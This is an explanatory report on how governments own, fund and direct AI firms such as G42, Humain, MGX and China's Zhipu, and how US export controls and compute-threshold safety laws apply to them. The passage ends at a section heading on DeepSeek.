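# State-linked AI firms: G42, Humain, China's state-backed labs and the reach of compute rules

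## What a state-linked AI firm is and which rules are in question

State-linked AI firms are companies and institutes that sell AI products and services but that a government can direct. They train or run large models, rent out data centres and sign contracts with foreign customers, and some have foreign shareholders. The most frequently cited examples are G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Humain in Saudi Arabia and a group of Chinese laboratories that depend on public money or public bodies. These firms matter for AI policy because governments have begun to regulate AI through compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, and wrote most of those rules with ordinary companies in mind.

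G42 sells cloud services and computing capacity. Microsoft owns a minority of its shares, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on its board. The chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, who led the board's review of 2025, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office. Fortune (2024) identified Tahnoon as the UAE's national security adviser in April 2024, and Fortune (2024) also described him as G42's controlling shareholder that June. An American official deciding whether G42 may buy advanced chips is therefore dealing with a company that is both Microsoft's business partner and chaired by a man who has held responsibility for a foreign country's security.

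### Four channels of control

A state-linked firm is a company or institute that operates commercially but that a state can direct through ownership, appointments, money or compulsion.

A state that owns most of a firm's shares can in principle elect its board and, through the board, hire or dismiss the chief executive. A state can have the same control without the shares if a ruler, ministry or party committee appoints the firm's leaders. Its financial influence can extend beyond investment, because an AI developer needs capital, customers, a great deal of electricity and a supply of chips, and in some countries one government provides or rations all of these. A state can also compel a firm by statute, by official order or by privately warning it what will happen if it refuses.

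Any of these can exist without the rest. Singapore's government owns large stakes in many of the country's listed companies through a holding company, Temasek, but directs them little. *Party Building or Noisy Signaling* (Lin and Milhaupt 2021) explains that safeguards, including constitutional provisions, keep politicians at a distance from the companies' decisions. By contrast, the US government's 2025 "golden share" in U.S. Steel carries no claim on profits but lets the president name a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. China Observers counts golden shares, along with Communist Party cells inside companies, among the means by which the Chinese party-state steers technology firms that call themselves independent.

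A state that funds a firm can control it as a majority shareholder would, even before it owns any shares. In March 2009 the Obama administration forced out the chief executive of General Motors by threatening to withhold further bailout funds. The government did not acquire its 60 per cent stake until June. The legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) mention the episode in *Beyond Ownership* to show that the line between public and private control blurs even in the United States.

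Their example of compulsion comes from the vitamin trade. In the early 2000s a Chinese chamber of commerce, one of a set of bodies staffed by former ministry officials, reviewed and approved the export prices of every Chinese vitamin C producer. American buyers sued some of the producers for price-fixing. The producers answered that the chamber was an instrument of the Chinese government's regulatory authority, and in 2021 a US appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of deference to Chinese law. Even a private firm can therefore defeat a foreign rule by pleading that its government required the conduct.

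Every government taxes, regulates and occasionally threatens companies, so a definition based on compulsion alone could make every firm state-linked. The word "direct" limits the definition. A state directs a firm when it can obtain a particular decision about what the firm builds or whom it serves, even if management objects, and management has no realistic way to refuse.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, falls on the other side of that line. In early 2026 the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company pressed for limits on military use of its technology, as Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* recounts. Anthropic went to court. In August 2026 one federal court found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation, but the following month an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.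 The government has put heavy pressure on Anthropic but does not direct it, since the company can challenge the government in court and sometimes win. The distinction is one of degree, and some firms will be hard to classify.

### Why the share register is a poor guide

Trade law, investment screening and corporate governance codes mostly sort companies by who owns them. Milhaupt and Zheng argue that this is misleading for China, where the state has less control over the firms it owns, and more over private firms, than its shareholdings suggest.

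Much of their evidence on state firms is about firms disobeying the state. In March 2010 SASAC, the agency that holds the state's shares in China's central state-owned companies, ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. By December 2012 fewer than a quarter had left, and many had expanded their property arms. SASAC also planned to fold about two dozen smaller companies into a single holding company, but a year after its launch the holding company had acquired only one. The state also didn't handle profits much like an owner. It collected no dividends from its companies between 1994 and 2007, and more than 92 per cent of the dividends that central state firms paid in 2012 went back to them as subsidies.

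When Beijing did get companies to comply, it usually acted as a regulator. For example, two state-owned liquor makers, Maotai and Wuliangye, dropped the minimum resale prices they had set for distributors after the national price regulator summoned their executives and warned them about antitrust law. The state used the regulator even though it could have given the same instruction through the companies' boards.

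Milhaupt and Zheng found that 95 of the founders or de facto controllers of China's hundred largest private companies were current or former members of party-state bodies such as people's congresses. The private carmaker Geely received $141 million in subsidies in 2011, equal to more than half its net profit. Huawei's employees hold its shares, yet in 1998 the Beijing headquarters of a state bank lent the company 3.9 billion yuan in buyer's credit, 45 per cent of the credit it extended that year.

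An ownership percentage may not settle whether a firm is state or private, and someone could defend either label for ZTE, a telecommunications equipment maker, from the same annual report. Its largest shareholder in 2012 was a holding company with 30.76 per cent. Two state entities owned 51 per cent of that holding company, and a private firm owned the other 49. The state's economic interest in ZTE by this route was under 16 per cent (0.51 × 30.76 ≈ 15.7), although state entities owned most of the shareholder with the largest block of votes. But under what ZTE called its "state-owned, privately managed" model, the state shareholders had signed the running of the firm over to the private minority in return for a guaranteed minimum return.

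Milhaupt and Zheng attribute the pattern to what they call capture. Large Chinese firms of every ownership type grow by staying close to officials, winning favours from them and delivering on the party's goals, so firm and state influence each other. This idea applies outside China more readily than the Chinese details do. At G42, for example, one man chairs the company and advises the government on security, so there may be no clear answer to whether the state controls the company or the company controls the state.

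The strongest reply rests on data that Milhaupt himself helped to collect. In 2015 the Communist Party began requiring state-owned companies to write the party into their charters. Some of the model text's ten provisions were symbolic, such as a reference to the party's constitution, while the most consequential ranked the party's say in decisions above the board's. The policy did not apply to private firms. Lin and Milhaupt found that between 2015 and 2018, just under 90 per cent of listed state firms adopted some of the provisions, compared with nearly 6 per cent of listed private firms. The private firms that did so mostly kept to the symbolic provisions.

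Ownership predicts this large gap. It also predicts differences among the state firms. SCCEI's *CCP Influence over China's Corporate Governance*, a Stanford summary of the study, notes that compliance was greater where the state held more of the shares directly and fewer corporate layers stood between it and the firm. Lin and Milhaupt instead emphasize the tenth of state firms that ignored a mandatory policy and the private firms that followed one they were not required to follow. They do not claim that ownership is irrelevant, and neither did the 2015 article.

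The reply has since weakened, because by 2022 almost half of China's listed private companies had written the party into their charters. CSIS's *Unpacking Linkages Between the Chinese State and Private Firms* still finds significant differences between state and private firms, but warns that new rules threaten the private firms' independence. Shareholdings seem to be good evidence about firms as a group but weak evidence about any one firm. A regulator deciding a single licence application therefore needs to know who can remove the chief executive and who supplies the firm's money, power and chips.

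### Sber, MGX and Intel

Sber, Russia's largest bank, develops the GigaChat family of language models. The Russian Finance Ministry holds 50 per cent of the bank's capital plus one voting share, according to AK&M's *The Savings Bank intends to allocate 850.2 billion rubles*. Unlike the Chinese companies that Milhaupt and Zheng studied, Sber pays its owner large dividends. TASS reported that half of the 786.9 billion roubles in dividends it paid in 2025 went to the treasury.

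Sber is a hard case because AI is one activity of a very large bank. The definition can still cover Sber, since a state that directs the bank also directs its models, and chief executive Herman Gref calls AI a key driver of growth. The bigger difficulty for regulators is that Washington cannot threaten to close a market to Sber that it closed years ago. OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, still had Sberbank on its lists in March 2026. The bank nonetheless earned a record 1.7 trillion roubles ($22 billion) in 2025, its third straight year of growth, according to The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Reports Record $22Bln Profit in 2025* (2026).

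MGX raises a different question, which is whether a state-linked investor controls the companies it invests in. MGX is an Abu Dhabi technology investor that G42 and the state fund Mubadala founded in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs it. It co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, the fifth time it had added to its original investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX is plainly state-linked, but on this evidence OpenAI is not. One minority investor among many can decline to put in more money, but it cannot choose OpenAI's chief executive or tell the company which customers to serve. The assessment would change if MGX had a board seat or a veto over where OpenAI builds its data centres, or if OpenAI became unable to raise its next round without Abu Dhabi. Five follow-on investments do not prove that kind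 of dependence, but they are a reason to keep checking.

Measured by ownership and appointments, the written terms of the US government's deal with Intel, the American chipmaker, give it very little control, but the practice suggests more. Under the deal, which Intel announced in August 2025, the government agreed to take 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9 per cent stake, and to pay with $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded. The holding is passive, with no board seat or special right to information, and the government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. A five-year warrant would let it buy another 5 per cent, but only if Intel's share of its own chip-manufacturing business drops below 51 per cent.

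The way the government obtained the stake looks different. Earlier that month President Trump had called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House, and Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the investment plan grew out of that meeting. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises documents from a shareholder lawsuit, including Intel's notes of a call with a Commerce Department lawyer. According to the notes, the lawyer warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers reject the plaintiff's charge of extortion, arguing that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December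 2026.

The relationship did not stay passive in the ordinary sense, either. Before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026, Tan called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved of it, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The announced terms did not require Lutnick's approval. The sale, later raised to $20 billion, dilutes the government's stake below 9.9 per cent, but the government still holds 433.3 million shares, which Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, valued at about $24 billion in early November.

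If the plaintiff's account holds up, the US government obtained a major decision from a reluctant board, which makes Intel state-linked at least for that decision. The four channels describe a relation between a firm and a government, so they can apply even when the government is a democracy with working courts. A definition that left out American cases would amount to a list of countries Washington distrusts.

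### Two families of compute rule

Civilian compute rules are non-military rules that govern AI through chips or computing power. The two kinds are export controls, which restrict who may obtain advanced chips, and safety laws, which place duties on a developer once a training run passes a certain size.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the US export controls that matter most for AI under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An export licence is the government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. It can carry conditions, such as regular reports or a ban on certain users, and BIS can withdraw it if the holder breaks them. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the goods, their destination, the recipient and how the recipient will use them.

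The EAR sort destination countries into groups. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and a chip that moves freely to an ally may need a licence to go there. For recipients, BIS looks mainly at the end user, the party that finally receives and uses the item. If a server passes from its manufacturer to a distributor and then to a data-centre company, the data-centre company is the end user. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named foreign parties. Exports to them need a licence, which BIS usually refuses. Huawei has been on the list since 2019. A sale to a firm can therefore need a licence because of where the firm is, because it is on the list, or because of the company it resells to.

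The safety laws count arithmetic. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single calculation such as one multiplication, and a FLOP threshold is the number of them in training above which the duties begin. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California's law on frontier developers starts at 10^26. A common approximation for the compute that training takes is

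C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which puts it over the European line and under the Californian one.

The same calculation connects the two families of rules. If a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, 10,000 such chips would need about 52 days to train this model. A government can therefore limit who is able to cross the threshold by controlling chip sales, and it can use the threshold to regulate what people do with the chips they have.

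### The party the rules have in mind

Both families rely on deterrence, and deterrence can be put as a simple comparison. A firm that cares about money will comply when

p × L > B

where p is the chance that a regulator discovers a breach, L is what the firm would then lose and B is what it gains by breaking the rule. Under export controls the main loss is the licence, and with it the next shipment of chips. Under a safety law it is a fine, or the right to sell in a market such as the EU. For a private company these losses land on shareholders and managers, who can weigh them against the gain.

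A state can change every term. It can reduce p by keeping foreign inspectors out of a data centre on its own soil. It can reduce L by covering the firm's losses, much as Beijing returned dividends to its state companies as subsidies. L is also smaller for a laboratory that trains a model only for its own government, because it has no European customers to lose. B may not be financial if the government wants a model for its intelligence service or refuses to depend on foreigners.

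The rules can still work when a firm is state-backed. After American officials objected to G42's ties with Chinese hardware suppliers, the company said it would cut them. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023, "We cannot work with both sides." Abu Dhabi had a great deal to lose, because the chips it wanted were American. The threat of losing access to those chips would have little effect on Sber, although both firms answer to governments and Sber's ownership is much clearer than G42's.

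## How Abu Dhabi and Riyadh own and direct G42 and Humain

G42's decision to drop its Chinese suppliers was partly the company's and partly the Emirati government's, since Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan held senior posts in both. The Saudi government has a more direct line of control over Humain, because the crown prince heads the government and chairs both the company and the fund that owns it. Each firm also has American partners, customers and a chief executive who runs it from day to day, so its independence depends on the decision.

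### Who owns and runs G42

G42 began in 2018 under Sheikh Tahnoon's Royal Group, and its main funding has always come from the UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's state-owned investment funds, took a stake in 2020. As part of the deal, it transferred to G42 its cloud and cybersecurity business, Injazat, and Khazna, its company that builds and leases data centres. The Emirati radio station Hit 96.7 reported at the time that Mubadala did not disclose the size of its stake.

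American investors came later. The private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, a few months after Mubadala announced it would put $2 billion into a Silver Lake technology fund. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, and both firms hold minority stakes. The $15.2 billion that G42's board celebrated in 2025 is Microsoft's total spending on the UAE, of which the G42 shares are a small part. G42 rarely publishes figures about its equity, so outsiders know the main shareholders but not their percentages, and rely on press reports for the claim that Tahnoon is the controlling shareholder.

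The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven directors at G42's year-end board meeting in November 2025. Three hold senior posts in the Abu Dhabi state: Tahnoon; Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala; and Jassem Al Zaabi, who chairs the emirate's Department of Finance. Brad Smith of Microsoft and Egon Durban, the co-chief executive of Silver Lake, come from the American investors. The other two are G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman. If each director has one vote, the two American seats let the investors see what G42 is doing but not stop it. Microsoft has more control through a 2024 agreement that limits how G42 may use Microsoft's technology.

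Tahnoon, still the UAE's national security adviser, is a brother of its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. Besides G42 and MGX, he chairs the $1 trillion Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and a listed conglomerate, International Holding Company, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026). He also led another state fund, the $263 billion ADQ, until January 2026, when Abu Dhabi folded it into a new fund under its crown prince, Sheikh Khaled. The Circuit's *L'Imad takes over ADQ in shake-up of Abu Dhabi wealth funds* reports that the order came from the Supreme Council for Financial and Economic Affairs, which oversees the emirate's main state funds and its oil company. The transfer shows that others in Abu Dhabi can take state funds out of Tahnoon's control.

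### Customers, data centres and orders

State bodies are also among G42's important customers and partners. The oil company ADNOC owns 49 per cent of AIQ, an AI venture, and G42's data analytics company, Presight, owns the other 51 per cent. The deal that set this split also gave ADNOC 4 per cent of Presight, according to JPT's *ADNOC and G42 Bring Presight into AI Venture AIQ*. In November 2026 ADNOC signed an agreement with G42 and OpenAI to deploy frontier AI, which *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI* (Gnana, 2026) describes as a first for the energy sector.

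Khazna is the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE. Its owners have changed repeatedly, but it has stayed under Abu Dhabi's control, and the same few people have overseen most of those owners. Mubadala handed it to G42 in 2020. By 2021 the state telecoms company e& owned 40 per cent and G42 the rest. In 2025 e& agreed to sell its share for $2.2 billion in a deal with G42, after which MGX and Silver Lake became minority shareholders, MEED reported.

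Another subsidiary, Core42, handles G42's cloud business. Its engineers aim to run customers' work on several makes of chip without customers having to notice which. Core42 has begun to compete in the United States, where it took 20 megawatts of capacity in a converted Minneapolis office building, according to Bloomberg's *UAE's AI Leader Anchors New Downtown Minneapolis Data Center* (2026).

Compulsion is the hardest of the four channels to observe at G42, because its chairman is also an official who could give the order. The best evidence comes from a visit to the UAE by American scholars in late 2024. Officials told them that the government would have to enforce a break with Chinese AI technology even if it hurt Emirati firms, according to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS also describes an older link between G42 and the security services.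 DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm, took part in hacking and surveillance of journalists and activists, according to a 2025 article in Wired. It dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it.

### MGX and the public institutes

Accounts of who owns MGX differ. A government-backed council for advanced technology announced it jointly with G42 and Mubadala. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) describes it as a vehicle that Abu Dhabi decided to create, backed by sovereign wealth. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Democratic members of the US Senate's banking committee, instead calls it "owned and controlled" by Tahnoon. The report attacks the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, including Tahnoon's stake in the family's cryptocurrency company.

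The Democrats' claim that Tahnoon controls MGX is easier to defend than their claim that he owns it, because he chairs both MGX and one of its founders. Mubadala's part in the fund makes the ownership claim harder to support. When MGX considered raising up to $25 billion from outside investors, Mubadala and G42 were to remain its main backers, according to an agency report in Business Recorder. MGX has since raised $49 billion through an AI fund, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

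If MGX were Tahnoon's private property, a rule based on state ownership would not cover it. If it is a state fund, the emirate could put it under a new chairman, as it did with ADQ's assets. The evidence fits a state fund better, though G42's share brings Tahnoon's own interests into MGX.

Abu Dhabi also develops models in public institutes. Al Mubarak chairs the trustees of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded graduate university, and Peng Xiao is also a trustee. In 2023 MBZUAI produced the Arabic model Jais with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras. In 2025 MBZUAI and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters built on Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Because anyone can download Qwen2.5, G42 can benefit from Chinese research without using Chinese servers.

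The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), the Abu Dhabi laboratory that develops the Falcon models, is less closely tied to G42. It belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body, and can train and publish models without a G42 subsidiary. Its Falcon 180B, released in 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, that training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over a third of the European threshold. A rule that covered only G42 would not apply to TII.

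### The break with Huawei

Before 2023 G42 worked closely with Chinese companies. Huawei supplied servers and other data-centre equipment, the genetics company BGI was a partner, and G42 owned about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that American officials had warned G42 and Emirati intelligence about these ties. The officials feared that China was using the relationship for espionage, and that G42 could give China access to advanced AI technology and to Americans' genetic data from COVID tests.

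Peng Xiao then pledged in December to drop Chinese suppliers, which meant phasing out purchases from Huawei, Fortune reported. He presented it as a commercial choice and said of Chinese AI firms, "they're not leaders in this domain". He also maintained that G42 had always handled data carefully and that no sensitive information had leaked from its data-centre link in the United States.

G42 does seem to have removed the Chinese hardware. A G42 representative told the CSIS group that the company had scrapped Chinese equipment worth between $1.7 billion and $2 billion, although another admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers strip out Huawei machines. Microsoft was not a neutral witness, because it wanted export licences for the UAE. But visitors can check what equipment is in a building, and G42 would have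 risked its most important partnership by faking the removal.

A senior G42 representative said the company had "willingly" sold its passive stakes in the Chinese technology firms ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023 to make its position clear. G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42X Fund, told the Financial Times in February 2024 that it had divested from all its investments in China. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company.

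According to CSIS, Tahnoon also oversees Lunate. Its first large investors were ADQ, which he then chaired, and Chimera Investment, which Semafor also links to him. CSIS considers the transfer more a reorganisation than a true divestment, and Senate Banking Democrats see it as an attempt to hide G42's ties to Beijing. The Democrats also repeat a Financial Times report that US intelligence had found G42 supplying American technology that China used to improve its missiles. That charge is far more serious than owning shares, but their report offers no evidence for it beyond the newspaper's account.

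G42's answer is accurate but incomplete. The company no longer held the shares, and it had never said that nobody else in Abu Dhabi would hold them. A passive stake in ByteDance also doesn't give a Chinese engineer access to an American chip, so the servers mattered much more than the shares for diversion (chips, or their output, reaching a forbidden user). But the transfer also showed that an official who oversees several companies can carry out one company's promise while keeping the asset in another.

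CSIS gives another reason for doubt: Beijing did not publicly complain about the discarded equipment, although it had retaliated against other countries for similar steps, which could point to a quiet understanding. This argument seems weak, because Emirati officials told the same visitors that China was pressing them hard in private. Beijing may also have preferred not to quarrel openly with a country whose non-oil trade with China reached $82 billion in 2023.

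The second is stronger, because it concerns other Emirati companies. In February 2024, while G42 was leaving Huawei, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on making its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. e& still owned 40 per cent of Khazna at the time. Peng Xiao could bind G42, but he had no authority over e& or Lunate. Only someone with authority over all three could have made the promise for the whole group. One government strategist also privately told the CSIS visitors that a complete break with China was "anathema" to Emirati policymakers.

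### Humain and the crown prince

Humain belongs to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, launched the company on 12 May 2025, in the week of President Trump's visit to Riyadh. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) names him as chairman of both Humain and PIF. The company's mandate covers data centres, cloud services, models and investment, and includes bringing existing data-centre projects together.

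Aramco, the state oil company, may become Humain's second shareholder. In October 2025 it signed a term sheet for a "significant minority stake", with PIF keeping the majority, according to Argaam's *Aramco to acquire minority stake in HUMAIN, PIF retains majority holding* (2025). The term sheet was non-binding, and the deal still needed final documents and regulatory approval, as Arabian Business noted. Bloomberg's *Middle East's AI Champions Are Drawing Firepower From Oil Giants* (2025) was therefore premature in describing the stake two days later as already acquired. Aramco was to contribute its subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq, according to Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN*.

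Adding Aramco as a second owner alongside PIF would change little about who Humain answers to, because Yasir Al-Rumayyan is both governor of PIF and chairman of Aramco, according to his biography in Reliance Industries' *Board of Director*.

The company also borrows from the state. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that it signed financing deals worth $667 million with Infra, Saudi Arabia's national infrastructure fund, in November 2026. Formal compulsion would add very little to this kind of control, but the crown prince has used compulsion against others, so a Saudi executive understands the possible consequences of refusal without a written order. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities, acting for an anti-corruption committee that he headed, detained princes, ministers and businessmen in Riyadh's Ritz-Carlton hotel and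 released most of them after they agreed to hand over money or assets.

Humain's models also came from the state. The government's data and AI authority, SDAIA, first developed ALLaM, a family of Arabic language models, and Humain took it over. The company now offers ALLaM to the public through an assistant, Humain Chat. It also sells computers and business software.

Humain relies on foreign partners for infrastructure. It announced a joint investment of more than $5 billion with Amazon's cloud company, AWS, in May 2025 and a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI that November. In February 2026 it said it had invested $3 billion in xAI, which was also one of its intended customers.

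Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) names eight American technology partners of Humain, including Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Microsoft, and no partners from other countries. Humain started about a year and a half after Xiao's pledge, so it could choose its suppliers knowing what Washington wanted. The list is good evidence that Humain is avoiding Chinese suppliers, but it doesn't prove that Humain has ruled them out.

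The kingdom itself has stayed more open to China. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) contrasts the UAE's reliance on American chips with warmer Saudi ties to Chinese firms, including a deal with the Beijing hardware maker Lenovo to build servers in Saudi Arabia. Lenovo's partner in that deal is Alat, another PIF company chaired by the crown prince. Alat's chief executive at the time, Amit Midha, said in May 2024 that the company would divest from China if the United States asked it to. As with G42 and e&, Humain's choice of suppliers need not bind Alat.

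### What the two firms have built

Data-centre companies usually state capacity as electric power rather than number of chips. Khazna and G42 were building three UAE sites for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100. According to CSIS, each 30-megawatt site would hold about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 500 per megawatt. Newer chips draw more power, so a megawatt supports fewer of them.

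The planned UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is far bigger. It was presented during Trump's visit in May 2025 and is to reach 5 gigawatts, equivalent to about 2.5 million H100s at the same ratio. Stargate UAE, a data centre for OpenAI and its partners, accounts for 1 gigawatt. According to Semafor, G42 was still negotiating with AWS, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI over the rest in September 2025 and had signed none of them. G42 also hoped to sell space for "digital embassies", where foreign governments would keep copies of their data in case of disaster or attack.

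Much less is in operation. Washington cleared the first 35,000 advanced chips for G42 in November 2025, and in January 2026 Peng Xiao said the first deliveries would bring 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online, which is a fifth of Stargate and 4 per cent of the campus. In September, TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* still reported the figure as Xiao's forecast. Iran has also threatened to attack the site.

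On 31 August 2026, Humain, AMD and Cisco announced that a system of AMD's MI355X chips was running in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The three companies plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 and as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030, as Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. AWS was also preparing to open its Saudi cloud project before the end of 2026, according to Combs's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026).

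The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that in October Humain added a plan for up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer. The plan would involve about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The full 84 megawatts would be 1.4 per cent of Humain's overall target of 6 gigawatts by 2034.

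Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia can reach its targets with the chips it already has. For years to come, both will need American permission to get more, which gives Washington influence.

### What each firm can decide without its ruler

G42's managers have considerable freedom in carrying out the strategy. They can lease a building in Minneapolis, negotiate with tenants and look beyond Nvidia for chips. In December 2025 G42 disappeared from the list of investors in the chipmaker Cerebras, whose plans to go public had stalled over its ties to G42, but G42 remained its biggest customer, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). One G42 executive told the CSIS visitors that the cost of meeting American security conditions was driving customers to competitors.

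G42's executives could not choose between Washington and Beijing on their own, because the choice affects the UAE's defence and trade, and Tahnoon is responsible for the country's security as well as for the company. A large campus also needs land, power and an understanding between two governments. G42 executives have explored selling a majority to American companies, but a sale that ended Tahnoon's control would need his consent and, in practice, probably the president's.

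The views of G42's chairman, Tahnoon, may in turn shape much of the government's policy. He reportedly believes that AI will soon do any job a person can and that this will transform national security.

At Humain, chief executive Tareq Amin can choose between AMD and Nvidia, sign customers and decide which products to sell. He would need the crown prince's agreement to issue enough shares to end PIF's majority, or to take on a Chinese partner at the risk of losing the American chip supply. Humain is preparing to sell shares to the public but has not set a date or size for the offering. Outside shareholders would probably get regular accounts and some protection against unfair deals with other state companies, but PIF could still keep its majority and the crown prince could remain chairman.

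## How the Chinese state funds, steers and compels its AI laboratories

At Humain, one man exercises both ownership and government authority. China's leading laboratories have a different structure. DeepSeek's founder runs the company himself, and Caproasia lists Zhipu's controlling shareholders as its founder, Tang Jie, and its chairman, Liu Debing. The officials who matter to both firms work in city investment funds, ministries, state telecoms companies and the internet regulator. They can influence a laboratory without owning it, and they sometimes want different things from it.

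Chinese developers fall roughly into three groups: public research institutes, companies that grew with city government funding, and companies that private founders built without it.

### The Beijing Academy and other public institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit institute that opened in 2018 with backing from the science ministry and the Beijing city government. In 2021 it released WuDao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor, led the project. He had co-founded Zhipu two years earlier, and it was still a small company. One of his former students, Yang Zhilin, later founded Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. Some of the people behind China's private laboratories therefore learned to build very large models on public projects.

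Other cities have their own institutes. Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, develops the Intern family of open models. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a 200-billion-parameter language model, on 2,048 Huawei processors in 2021. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China the following year.

State control is easy to establish at such institutes because public bodies fund them and have a say in who leads them. The institutes also have few paying customers abroad, so a foreign regulator gains little leverage by threatening to close a market to them.

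### Zhipu and its city investors

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua research and makes the GLM models. Its revenue was 312.4 million yuan in 2024, according to The Exchange Asia's *China’s AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers*. In the first half of 2025, its revenue was about 190 million yuan, according to prospectus figures reproduced by Webull, and its net loss was 2.36 billion yuan, according to Caixin (2026). Zhipu was losing more than 12 yuan for every yuan of revenue, so it depended on investors to survive.

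Many of those investors were cities. In March 2025 Zhipu announced three investments: more than 1 billion yuan from a group that included Hangzhou city funds, 500 million from a state company in Zhuhai, and 300 million from Chengdu. Two Shanghai state companies added 1 billion in July. These four deals come to about 2.8 billion yuan, a third of the roughly 8.3 billion Zhipu raised in eight rounds before listing its shares.

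All four came after Washington put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. The cities may not have meant to compensate the company, since DeepSeek had just become world-famous and local governments were competing to have an AI champion of their own. But public money still reduced the harm an American penalty could do.

Cities can also bring in customers. The Exchange Asia reports that local government funds helped Zhipu win contracts with state-owned enterprises that wanted AI systems built for them. A city that owns a few per cent of Zhipu, too little to outvote its founders, can still have a good deal of influence if it also introduces the company to buyers.

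This dependence has weakened since Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The offering raised HK$4.17 billion and valued the company at $7.1 billion. By June its market value had reached $119 billion, according to Caproasia. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Zhipu was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. That is nearly twice the total it had raised privately. Zhipu no longer needs Chengdu's 300 million, but China's securities regulator must register any share offering in Shanghai.

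### DeepSeek and other privately founded firms

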